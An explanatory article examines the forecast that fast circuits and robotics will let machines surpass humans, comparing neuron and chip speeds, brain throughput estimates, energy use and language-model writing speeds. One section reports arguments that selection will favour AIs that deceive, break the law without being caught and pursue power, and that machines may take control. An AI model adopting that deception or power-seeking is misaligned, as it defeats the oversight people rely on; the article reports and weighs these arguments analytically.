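# The forecast that fast circuits and robotics will let machines surpass humans

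## What the forecast says and who has made it

Electronic circuits switch millions of times faster than nerve cells fire. Since the mid-twentieth century, mathematicians, engineers and philosophers have used this fact to forecast that machines will surpass humans in nearly all abilities. They expect speed to give machines superior thinking, and robotics to let machines act on physical objects. Some forecasters expect machines to surpass humans within a few years, some within decades, and some allow that it could take centuries. They also disagree about whether humans should fear it.

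Set out as an argument, the forecast has four premises:

1. Circuits are far faster than neurons, the cells that do the brain's signalling (fast hardware).
2. Machines will turn that speed into thinking that is both quicker and better than a person's (fast and better thought).
3. Robotics will let machines handle natural objects, and not only the identical parts on an assembly line (capable robots).
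4. Manufacturers will build enough such machines to matter (enough robots).

The conclusion is that machines will exceed humans in nearly all abilities.

Each premise supports a different part of the forecast. Without the premise about thought, fast hardware yields only a very good calculator. A machine that thinks superbly but has no body would still need people to lay its cables and repair its cooling pipes. A single machine would be enough to show that machines can surpass people, but the premise about numbers matters because the number built determines whether that ability changes anything outside the laboratory. The conclusion could still be true if one premise were false. Machines could come to out-think people by a route that depends little on raw speed, and some of the best-known versions of the forecast propose one.

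### Neurons, chips and the ways to measure speed

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons and sends out its own signal when their combined input is strong enough. This signal, called a spike, is an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second. It travels along the cell's output fibre to its junctions with other cells, called synapses, where it triggers the release of chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Learning changes the strength of the synapses. Even a fast neuron fires only a few hundred times a second.

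A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A small voltage turns it on or off, and engineers wire billions of them together on a chip so that the state of some determines the state of others. The chip keeps them in step with a clock, a signal that ticks at a regular rate, and moves on to its next step at each tick. A two-gigahertz clock ticks two billion times a second. The component speed ratio is how many times faster one electronic component switches or signals than one neuron, usually given as a million or more.

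The ratio between the speeds of single parts does not determine how fast a whole brain or computer works, because both divide work among many parts. In serial work, each step depends on the one before. For example, nobody can work out where a billiard ball will be after its fortieth bounce without first working out the thirty-ninth. Parallel work can be divided into parts that are done at the same time. To add a million numbers, a thousand clerks can add a thousand each and then combine their totals. The brain is slow at each step but has billions of neurons working in parallel. A conventional processor does a few things at a time, very quickly. The chips that run today's AI fall in between, with thousands of arithmetic units each.

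Throughput is the number of operations a system completes per second, including those that run in parallel. Latency is the delay between an input and the response to it. A data centre that serves a million people at once has very high throughput, but each person may still wait ten seconds for an answer. A robot with a glass slipping through its fingers needs low latency, because it has to respond before the glass falls.

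Engineers usually state throughput in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. The unit suits AI because most current models are artificial neural networks, which take a great deal of multiplication and addition to run. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on a very large set of numbers, called its parameters. In training, a computer runs the model on examples, measures how good the output is, and adjusts the parameters to improve it. In a neural network, simple units add up weighted inputs and pass on the result, in a rough imitation of neurons. Most of this arithmetic is parallel, but some is serial, since a typical chatbot produces each word only after the one before.

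### Which premise each author relied on

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, gave an early version of the forecast in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme from Manchester. He said that once machines had begun to think, they would probably outstrip human powers before long. The advantages he named, that machines would not die and that they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, do not depend on circuit speed.

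The statistician Irving John Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, supplied the argument that later authors repeat most often. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good's argument relies on machines thinking better, and the improvement comes from design. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, since the usual method of producing human brains is easier. Good replied, without offering a calculation,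 that if anyone could build such a machine, it could probably be made ultraintelligent at double the cost.

Good was more careful about speed than many who came later. He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by about 1980, and thought a speed advantage over the brain of "say a million" likely. But he estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses, and concluded that fast pulses alone would probably not be enough. He thought the machine would have to be "ultraparallel", perhaps a vast artificial neural network with tiny radio transmitters in place of wires. But he allowed that a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations than the brain, because neurons are unreliable and the brain must spend part of its activity on redundancy.

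Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began his forecast in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* by estimating how many instructions per second a computer would need to match a brain. (An instruction is a very basic step, such as adding two ten-digit numbers.) He based the estimate on the retina, which contains a thin layer of circuitry that detects edges and movement in about a million small patches of the image. It does this roughly ten times a second in each patch, or ten million times a second in total. Moravec knew from his work on robot vision that a computer needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina's circuitry would take a billion instructions per second. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that circuitry. Multiplying and rounding up gives 100 trillion instructions per second, at least 10,000 times what a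 typical personal computer could do in 2008. The method assumes that a gram of brain does about as much computing as a gram of retina, and Moravec called the result coarse.

The estimate supports the forecast only if greater computing power will eventually lead to human-level mental abilities, an assumption Moravec stated openly. He said that if this assumption is wrong, people will someday find particular animal or human skills that robots cannot match even with computers as powerful as a whole brain. He saw no evidence of such skills at the time.

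Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, also relied on throughput, and above all on its price. He made the case in two books, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and summarised it in *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008). He plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy on 49 calculating machines of the twentieth century, and found that the doubling time was shrinking, from three years before 1950 to two years and then to one. He named the pattern the Law of Accelerating Returns and took it to hold for any evolutionary process, since each advance improves the means of making the next. His figure for the brain, 20 million billion calculations a second, is 200 times Moravec's. If a calculation and an instruction are roughly the same thing, throughput that doubles every year closes that gap in less than eight years, so neither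 author needed a precise figure.

Kurzweil considered processing power necessary but not sufficient. He expected the software to come from the brain. Researchers would scan a frozen brain slice by slice, or send microscopic robots through the blood vessels of a living one, and then rebuild what they found in a computer. He argued that machines that equaled humans would go on to surpass them because a machine could share what it had learned with billions of others at once, whereas a person who has learned French cannot download it into a friend.

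More recent versions of the forecast give circuit speed a larger role. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the firing rate of neurons with the clock rate of processors, but he distinguished a mind that is only faster from one that thinks better. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety put microprocessors at "a million to a billion times faster" than neurons. He argued that, all else being equal, an AI could think at least a million times faster than a person, so every second of a negotiation would give it the equivalent of 11 days to prepare its next move. The argument relies heavily on "all else being equal" to get from the speed of a component to the speed of a mind. Hendrycks supported this step by pointing to a pattern in games, where computers struggled at Go for a long time but were well ahead of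 human players soon after matching them. He also listed advantages that have little to do with clock rates, including perfect copying, near-perfect memory and the capacity to maintain relationships with millions of other AIs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have tried to estimate how much faster than humans machines could think. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they start from transistors that switch billions of times a second and neurons that fire at most a hundred times a second, a ratio of at least ten million. They then make what they consider a generous concession, that reproducing the effect of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations, each dependent on the last. Dividing ten million by a thousand, they conclude that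 a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a human.

The calculation leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no agreed figure for that, but they would be surprised if the shortest possible chain of dependent steps were well over a thousand. They present the 10,000 figure as a point about what physics permits on existing hardware. To reach that speed, people would first have to find out how to make computers do the right sort of computation.

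Robots get much less attention than brains in most of this literature. Good wanted his machine to be "somewhat of a robot" only because bodily activity is concrete and would make the machine easier to teach. Kurzweil gave a single sentence to the bodies machines would have, from humanoid robots to swarms of microscopic ones. Hendrycks considered machines' superiority in strength settled, since they can already out-drill any labourer, and expected the same to happen with thinking. However, the premise about natural objects requires machines that can do tasks like folding a shirt, which is very different from drilling rock.

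Moravec is the exception. He thought industrial robots already had arms good enough for manual work but lacked a computer able to guide them through unfamiliar surroundings. He expected the number of robots to grow as robot vacuum cleaners that sold well attracted investment, which would pay for cleaning robots with arms. Those would find more buyers, and capability, sales and quality would keep raising one another.

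Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, put economic and military pressure at the centre of *March of the Machines* (1997). He argued that firms would automate because it is profitable, and that arms races would push armies to give their robots more and more autonomy. He also argued that machines could expand almost without limit, into parts of space that people cannot reach. In critical reviews, Don Braben objected that Warwick never defined intelligence, though his whole thesis depends on it, and John Durant could not tell how seriously Warwick meant a passage in which the chess computer Deep Blue lets Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match on purpose.

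### Surpassing humans, doing it by a date, and doing harm

Most of these authors make three claims together: that machines will surpass humans, that they will do so by a certain time, and that this will be bad or good for humans. The claims need different evidence, and a person can accept the first while rejecting every proposed date and prediction of harm.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but the missed date doesn't refute his argument about machines that design machines. According to the blurb of Warwick's book, robots would have the brainpower of cats within five years and be more intelligent than humans in ten to fifty, a range that ends in 2047. Moravec gave 2040 for a robot with human intellectual abilities, and Kurzweil gave 2029 for mastery of the software. Forecasts sometimes claim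 less when they include a date. Hendrycks wrote that AIs could become more capable than humans "at essentially any task", but on timing he reported that many leading researchers expect AIs more capable than humans "in many ways" within a few decades or sooner. A forecast with no date is hard to refute because no deadline can pass. Moravec gave one of the few tests that could count against such a forecast, which is whether a skill stays out of machines' reach when computing power no longer explains the failure.

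The neuroscientist Christof Koch argued in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a review of Bostrom's book, that the danger lies in a machine's ultimate goals and has little to do with how smart it is. He suggested that even a program far below human level could trigger a war and profit from it if its only goal were to maximise investment returns.

Hendrycks predicted harm on separate grounds, arguing from natural selection. He argued that AI systems will vary, new ones will resemble old ones, and some will spread faster than others. Under those conditions, the traits that help a system spread will become common, and among AIs these are likely to include deception and the pursuit of power. In his example, an AI whose owner tells it not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break the law, so it will generally do better, and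 competitors will copy it. Fast hardware makes the machines more formidable and shortens their generations, but in this argument their selfishness comes from selection.

Other authors who expect machines to surpass humans differ widely about what will follow. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Warwick expected humanity to become an "insignificant historical dot". Turing told his radio audience to expect the machines to take control at some stage, which is not quite a prediction of harm. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their technology before the century is over, which would make it hard to say who had surpassed whom. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whom Hendrycks quotes with alarm, thinks it is fine that humans will not remain the crown of creation.

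Good thought an ultraintelligent machine could help or harm humanity. His paper begins with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He added that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, but he allowed that it might make the human race redundant. C. F. Carter had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good thought that valuing the machine at a million Keyneses might not be extravagant, "although the sign is uncertain", meaning that its value could be negative.

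## How much faster circuits are than neurons

The premise about fast hardware is the easiest of the forecast's four to check, because biologists have timed neurons and engineers have timed circuits. A single circuit's top speed is one million to ten million times that of a single neuron, but a whole computer has a much smaller advantage over a whole brain. One of today's AI chips computes at roughly the same rate as the brain, according to a mid-range estimate of how much computing the brain does.

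### How fast neurons fire

The fastest-firing neurons in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, are the fast-spiking neurons, which control when neighbouring cells fire by inhibiting them. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, measured the maximum firing rates of 92 of them in slices of tissue that surgeons had removed from 24 patients. They passed a current into each cell for half a second at a time, raising it until the spikes began to shrink. On average, the cells sustained 338 spikes a second for the half-second, and their shortest gap between two spikes was equivalent to 453 a second. The fastest cell reached 856 a second for an instant. Nearly all the patients had epilepsy, which can make neurons unusually excitable, but the 13 cells from patients without it did not differ significantly.

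Most cortical neurons are pyramidal cells, which excite their neighbours and are much slower than fast-spiking neurons. *High-frequency, high-intensity electrical stimulation selectively activates human fast-spiking interneurons* reports that pyramidal cells responded reliably to 20 electrical pulses a second. At 50 or 100 pulses a second, their firing fell back to about its level at 20, while the fast-spiking neurons kept up.

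Neurons rarely fire at their maximum rate. *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia* uses recordings from macaques in which fast-spiking neurons deep in the brain fired about ten times a second at rest. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, writing when computers still ran on vacuum tubes, thought that nerve cells sometimes reached 200 pulses a second but usually averaged closer to 20.

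Later estimates of the average are much lower. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, settled on 0.1 to 1 spike a second. Carlsmith most trusted the evidence about energy use. A 2003 calculation found that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings may suggest higher averages because electrodes tend to pick up the busiest cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

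A spike also takes time to reach other cells. It travels at up to about 120 metres a second along the thickest fibres, which have fatty insulation, and at about a metre a second along thin, uninsulated ones. At the synapse, the release of chemicals and the next cell's response to them add roughly half a millisecond.

### How fast circuits switch

A transistor on a modern chip switches in a few trillionths of a second. The chip's clock must tick more slowly because a signal has to pass through a chain of transistors within each tick. AI accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks, run at about 2 gigahertz, and the fastest desktop processors reach about 6. Dividing 2 billion ticks a second by 200 spikes a second for a neuron gives a component speed ratio of ten million.

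The ratio depends on which neuron is used. The fastest cell in the study by Wang and colleagues fired 856 spikes a second, which lowers the ratio to 2.3 million, while an average neuron at one spike a second raises it to two billion. The higher figure is misleading because it compares a neuron's average rate with a chip's maximum, and most of the transistors on a chip don't switch at every tick. The ratio has also grown as electronics improved. McCulloch judged nerve cells to be about a thousandth as fast as vacuum tubes. Greer (2013), in *Turing*, quotes a textbook on neural networks that gives a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second) for a logic gate and several milliseconds for a neuron, a ratio of about a million.

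Signal speed gives a ratio of similar size in theory. Light travels at 300 million metres a second, 2.5 million times as fast as signals in the fastest nerve fibres, which travel at 120 metres a second. But signals in a chip's wires travel far slower than light. A wire has resistance, and it also has capacitance, which means that charge must flow into it before its voltage changes. The transistor at one end has to charge the whole wire through that resistance before the signal reaches the far end. Doubling the wire's length doubles both its resistance and its capacitance, so the delay quadruples.

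Engineers limit the problem by breaking long wires into short stretches with an amplifier between them. The delay then grows only in proportion to the length, though each amplifier adds a little delay. Signals cross a chip at a few per cent of the speed of light, or around ten million metres a second. That is about 80,000 times as fast as the fastest nerve fibre, far less than 2.5 million times. A signal at that speed travels about 5 millimetres in one tick of a 2-gigahertz clock, which is less than a fifth of the width of the largest chips.

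Clock rates themselves have barely risen for twenty years. They increased about a hundredfold between 1990 and 2004, when Intel sold a processor that ran at 3.8 gigahertz, and have not even doubled since. The reason is heat. The power that a chip uses in switching is proportional to its capacitance, its clock rate and the square of its voltage:

power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × clock rate

Until the mid-2000s, each generation of smaller transistors worked at a lower voltage, so designers could raise the clock rate without making a given area of chip any hotter. The voltage stopped falling at around one volt, because a transistor that switches on at a very low voltage never switches off completely, and the current that leaks through it rises exponentially as designers lower the voltage further. Without a drop in voltage to compensate, raising the clock rate makes the chip hotter.

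Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip, so they used the extra ones to do more work in parallel. Almost all the growth in computing power since then has come from parallel work, and the speed ratio between circuits and neurons has stayed about the same. The industry built something close to the "ultraparallel" machine that Good thought necessary in 1965, though it did so because of heat.

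### Why the ratio does not carry over to a whole machine

In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann compared neurons with electronic parts. Vacuum tubes and early transistors reacted 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast as neurons, but neurons took up 100 million to a billion times less space and used less energy by about the same factor. He divided the size advantage by the speed advantage and found that neurons could do about 10,000 times as many actions per second as electronic parts of the same total volume.

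He concluded that efficient brains would be mostly parallel and efficient machines mostly serial. He did not think this division settled the matter, because extra parts do not speed up serial work.

Miniaturisation has since removed the brain's advantage in size. Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator introduced in 2022, has 80 billion transistors on a piece of silicon smaller than a matchbox, while the brain has about 86 billion neurons. But a transistor does far less than a neuron, and the brain still has many more working parts because each neuron has thousands of synapses.

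Their benefit to the brain is clear from how quickly people recognise things. A person can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. Each neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond. *Computing with structured connectionist networks* points out that this leaves time for only about a hundred steps in sequence, whereas the best AI programs of the time needed millions and were much less general. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard had described the same limit in the early 1980s, and the argument became known as the hundred-step rule.

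The rule shows that the brain must do a great deal of work in parallel at each step. This suggests that a fast clock is not enough, even though a 2-gigahertz processor ticks a billion times in the half-second a person takes to name a picture. But the rule also supports the forecast, because if recognition needs only a hundred steps in sequence, nothing about the task itself requires half a second. A machine that had as many working parts as the brain, and completed each step in one tick, would finish in 50 nanoseconds. It would be faster than the brain by the full ratio of their component speeds. Real chips fall short of that ratio because they have too few parts and too little room to connect them.

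### Estimates of the brain's throughput

To compare a whole brain with a whole computer, researchers need a figure for the brain's throughput. They cannot measure this directly, because neurons do not do arithmetic the way chips do. Instead, they estimate how much arithmetic a computer would need for the same tasks.

Moravec (1998) gave an earlier version of his estimate from the retina in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*. He took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina and arrived at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). That is 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second, the same as his later figure.

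Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose machine, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, so he counted the closeness of the contest as support. The check is weak because nobody knows how efficiently a brain plays chess. If the estimate had been ten times higher, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have seemed just as plausible.

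A computer that runs 10¹⁴ instructions a second can spend 1,000 of them on each of 100 billion neurons. Moravec accepted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but he assumed very efficient programs that reproduce the combined behavior of groups of about a thousand neurons. On that assumption, he predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. That hardware prediction was about right. A graphics card that Nvidia sold to gamers for $1,600 in 2022 comes within 20% of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at ordinary precision and exceeds it at lower precision.

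Counting synapses is the more common method. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who consulted more than 30 experts, started with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. That gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second. In the simplest model, each spike raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by a set amount, which takes one addition, so the brain's signalling would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

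Real synapses are more complicated, and learning changes them. One researcher Carlsmith cites allowed 40 operations per spike just to model how a synapse's effect builds up and fades over 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith extended the top of his range to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which leaves room for about a hundred operations per spike. The range starts at 10¹³ FLOP/s, and he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He warned that this software may be very hard to create.

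The firing rate explains much of the disagreement between earlier authors. Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations a second to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. If he had used one spike a second instead of 200 calculations, his method would have given 10¹⁴, the same as Moravec's figure.

The brain's energy use also sets an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy (Landauer's principle), so a brain that uses 20 watts can erase at most around 10²² bits a second. Carlsmith gave a probability of under 10% that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s to match the brain's abilities. The much larger figures in the literature, up to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, are for simulating the brain's individual molecules. A machine could do what a brain does without reproducing every molecule.

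Some estimates near the top of the range count extra computation in the branches through which neurons receive signals. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers reached 10²¹ FLOP/s this way. *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near* objects that he did not allow for shortcuts that programmers may find to do what evolution did by brute force. It also notes that the brain had to run on 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, so some of its odd design may have little to do with intelligence.

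None of these methods finds the minimum. Carlsmith compared them to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to build another but not the fewest that would work. He also warned that the experts willing to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures, and that neuroscience knows too little to settle the question. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when he wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

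### A brain's worth of computing on one chip

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which are more precise than Carlsmith thought the brain's signals require. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is the right figure for the brain, one chip has enough arithmetic capacity to run the equivalent of a brain in real time, but no faster.

The chip's speed makes up for its shortage of parts. At 2 billion ticks a second, it reaches 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by doing 500,000 operations per tick. The brain's 100 trillion synapses each receive one spike a second, which comes to the same 10¹⁵ FLOP/s if imitating each spike takes ten operations. The chip's total already includes its ten-million-fold advantage in speed per part.

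Even this comparison overstates what the chip can do, because programs rarely reach a chip's peak rate and simulating a brain also takes memory. Moravec allowed one byte per synapse, which comes to 100 terabytes for 100 trillion synapses. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so storing the synapses would take 1,250 H100s. Carlsmith mentions a researcher who ran a brain simulation without enough memory for its synapses, so the program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

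A machine with 1,250 H100 chips could do enough arithmetic to run the brain 1,250 times faster than real time, but memory would limit it to a much lower speed. Each H100 can read about 3.3 terabytes a second from its memory, or about 4,200 terabytes a second for all 1,250 together. If each spike requires reading one byte, running the brain in real time takes 100 terabytes a second, so the machine could run it at most about 40 times faster than real time. This estimate is rough, and different software could change it a good deal, but it shows why throughput in FLOP/s can overstate the speed of a whole machine.

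A million-fold speed-up would need 10²¹ FLOP/s, or a million H100s, and every communication delay in the brain would have to shrink by the same factor. A signal that takes a millisecond to pass between two areas of the brain would have to arrive within a nanosecond, in which light travels only 30 centimetres. A million accelerators, with their power supplies and cooling, fill buildings hundreds of metres across, so no improvement in wiring could get signals across them in time.

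A thousand-fold speed-up is less clearly out of reach. The same signal would have a microsecond (a millionth of a second), long enough for light to travel 300 metres, but a data centre's network switches alone can easily use up that time. These limits apply most strictly to a machine that sends messages between distant parts as often as the brain does. Software that kept most of its work within one chip would be less affected, but would have to divide up the task very differently.

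Without fast communication, the million chips could still run a million brain equivalents side by side, each in real time. Total throughput would still be 10²¹ FLOP/s, but none of the brain equivalents would think faster than a person. Companies already use data centres in a similar way, running many copies of a language model at once, none of which produces text anywhere near a million times faster than a person.

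### Hardware that does run faster than biology

Neuromorphic chips come closer to keeping the speed ratio between electronic components and neurons. They imitate neurons with dedicated circuits instead of calculating what a neuron would do. In BrainScaleS, a system built by physicists at Heidelberg University, each artificial neuron has a capacitor, a part that stores electric charge, in place of the cell's membrane. Incoming spikes add charge, which gradually leaks away. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the circuit sends out its own spike.

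The capacitor is so small relative to the currents feeding it that it charges and drains thousands of times faster than a real membrane. The first version of BrainScaleS ran about 10,000 times faster than biology, so a day of neural activity took less than nine seconds. Its successor runs about 1,000 times faster. Researchers value the speed for studying learning and development, which take too long to observe in real time.

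BrainScaleS can do this because each neuron has its own circuit, so no circuit has to simulate several neurons in turn. But the first version fitted only about 200,000 neurons and 40 million synapses on a silicon wafer 20 centimetres across. The human brain has more than 400,000 times as many neurons.

Higher speed also makes artificial neurons harder to connect. A cell that would fire ten times a second in a brain fires 100,000 times a second when run 10,000 times faster, and the wiring has to deliver every spike on time. This gets harder as the number of neurons and the distances between them grow. BrainScaleS is good evidence that small networks of neuron-like circuits can run thousands of times faster than biological neurons, but nobody has done this with a network the size of a human brain.

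### How much energy each uses

The brain still has a large advantage in energy. It runs on roughly 20 watts, as Mordecki (2026), in *Hostages*, notes in a comparison of brains with language models. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. How the two compare for the same work depends almost entirely on the estimate of the brain's throughput:

| Throughput needed to match the brain | H100 chips needed | Power | Compared with the brain's 20 watts |
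|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | a hundredth of one | 7 watts | about a third |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1 | 700 watts | 35 times |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100 | 70 kilowatts | 3,500 times |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 1 million | 700 megawatts | 35 million times |

These figures are for chips running at their peak rate, and leave out cooling, networks and the extra chips needed for memory. At the lowest estimate, silicon would already be more efficient than the brain in arithmetic. If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, silicon is still less efficient, but the gap is narrowing. Nvidia's B200 does a little over twice as much 16-bit arithmetic as its predecessor, the H100, and uses about 1,000 watts, or roughly 450 watts for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. With 8-bit numbers, which Carlsmith guessed would be precise enough, that falls to about 220 watts, or 11 times what the brain uses.

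The last row of the table also gives the power needed to run a 10¹⁵ FLOP/s brain a million times faster than real time, which is about the output of a large power station. Such a machine would use no more energy per unit of thinking than one H100 running in real time, because it would do the same work in a millionth of the time. But it would have to draw all that power and remove the heat at once, while keeping its chips close enough together for signals to arrive in time. Packing the chips more tightly shortens the delays but makes the heat harder to remove.

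Training widens the gap. According to Mordecki, training the largest models takes megawatts of power for months and about 10¹³ words or word fragments, whereas a person meets perhaps 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood. Even one megawatt for one month comes to 720 megawatt-hours, about 200 times what a 20-watt brain uses in twenty years. But a developer uses this energy only once per model and can spread it over as many copies as the hardware allows.

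## Whether faster hardware gives faster and better thinking

The forecast's second premise is that fast circuits will let machines think faster and better than people. Leading language models already write about 20 to 35 times as fast as people speak or type, but this advantage is several hundred thousand times smaller than the speed advantage of their components. More computing time also improves their answers, though each further improvement takes more than the last. Even extremely fast thinking makes most projects only a few times faster, because they also involve other work that takes time.

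### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In English, a token averages about three-quarters of a word. To produce one, the model turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers with its own parameters and sends the result to the next layer. The last layer gives a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program picks one, usually from among the most probable, adds it to the text and runs the stack again.

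A language model writes serially, since each token has to wait for the one before it and each layer for the previous layer. It can read a long document far faster than it can write one, because all the document's tokens are available from the start and the chips can process them together at each layer.

Memory limits how fast most models can write, because the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory for every new token. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each and runs on a single H100, which reads 3.3 terabytes a second. Fetching 70 gigabytes takes about 21 milliseconds, so the model can write at most 47 tokens a second. Each token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and the chip could do that arithmetic for 7,000 tokens a second.

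Companies use the spare arithmetic capacity to serve many people at once, since one read of the parameters can add a token to each of a hundred conversations. This raises throughput but doesn't make each person's answer arrive sooner.

Dividing a model among several chips speeds up a single conversation because each chip reads only its own share of the parameters. But the chips have to exchange results before the next layer can start. If each exchange takes ten microseconds and the model has a hundred layers, the exchanges alone take a millisecond per token, which limits the model to 1,000 tokens a second however many chips share the work. One partial workaround is to have a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass.

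Reasoning adds serial work. Developers train most leading models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, often in text that the user never sees. Each step can depend on earlier ones, so the model has to produce them in order, at the same speed as any other text.

### How fast models write, compared with people

Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which compares more than 250 models, listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 67 tokens a second in late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 89 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 94, each at its highest listed reasoning setting. The fastest model on the list, Celeris-1, generated 1,581 tokens a second but had no score on the company's index of model ability. The fastest model with a score, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, generated 428 tokens a second and scored 14, while Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, 60.

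*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives rates of 120 words a minute for an advanced typist and 160 for a talk that an audience can follow comfortably, and converts both into bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. English carries only about one bit per character, because readers can guess most letters from the ones before them. The table applies the same conversion to the models, counting five characters to a word.

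| | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Person typing | 120 | 10 |
| Person speaking to an audience | 160 | 13 |
| Person reading | 340 to 540 | 28 to 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3,000 | 250 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4,000 | 330 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4,200 | 350 |
| Celeris-1 | 71,000 | 5,900 |

The three leading models write 19 to 26 times as fast as a person speaks, 25 to 35 times as fast as a person types, and roughly 6 to 13 times as fast as a person reads. Celeris-1 writes about 450 times as fast as a person speaks. All of these ratios are far below a million, and below the 10,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares thought existing hardware could reach with the right software.

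Circuits lose most of their speed advantage over neurons because generating a token takes so many steps. A 2-gigahertz chip runs through about 30 million clock cycles in the time GPT-6 Astra takes to generate one token. The chip spends most of those cycles fetching parameters, doing arithmetic on them in batches and waiting for other chips.

Reasoning reduces the advantage further. In Artificial Analysis' speed test, GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting took 348 seconds to begin its answer, and Claude Opus 5.5 took 627 seconds. If Astra reasoned as fast as it wrote its answer, it first produced about 23,000 tokens, or roughly 17,000 words. A person could not write that much in six minutes, but might not need to write so much to reach an answer. Many questions that a specialist can answer immediately would take a model longer at this setting, and it would be too slow to steer a robot's hand.

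### Why people are so slow

Zheng and Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology, reviewed measurements of human performance going back most of a century. They found rates of around 10 bits a second in activities as different as typing, Tetris and memorising a pack of cards. Some of their figures are higher, including 39 bits a second for speech in 17 languages and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is only a rough estimate.

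Slow muscles do not explain the figure. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 12 bits a second, and then solved it in a little over seven seconds. If hands were much slower than perception, he would have spent far longer solving the cube than studying it.

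The rate counts only information that changes the outcome of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, gives the example of typing, where pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder does not, because the text stays the same. The rate also leaves out the processing behind each choice. The colour-sensing cells in one eye can take in about 1.6 billion bits a second, which the brain reduces to the few bits a typist needs. The 250 bits a second for GPT-6 Astra also leave out all the arithmetic behind each word. The comparison therefore covers only rates of output, not how much thought goes into a sentence, which for a person may be years.

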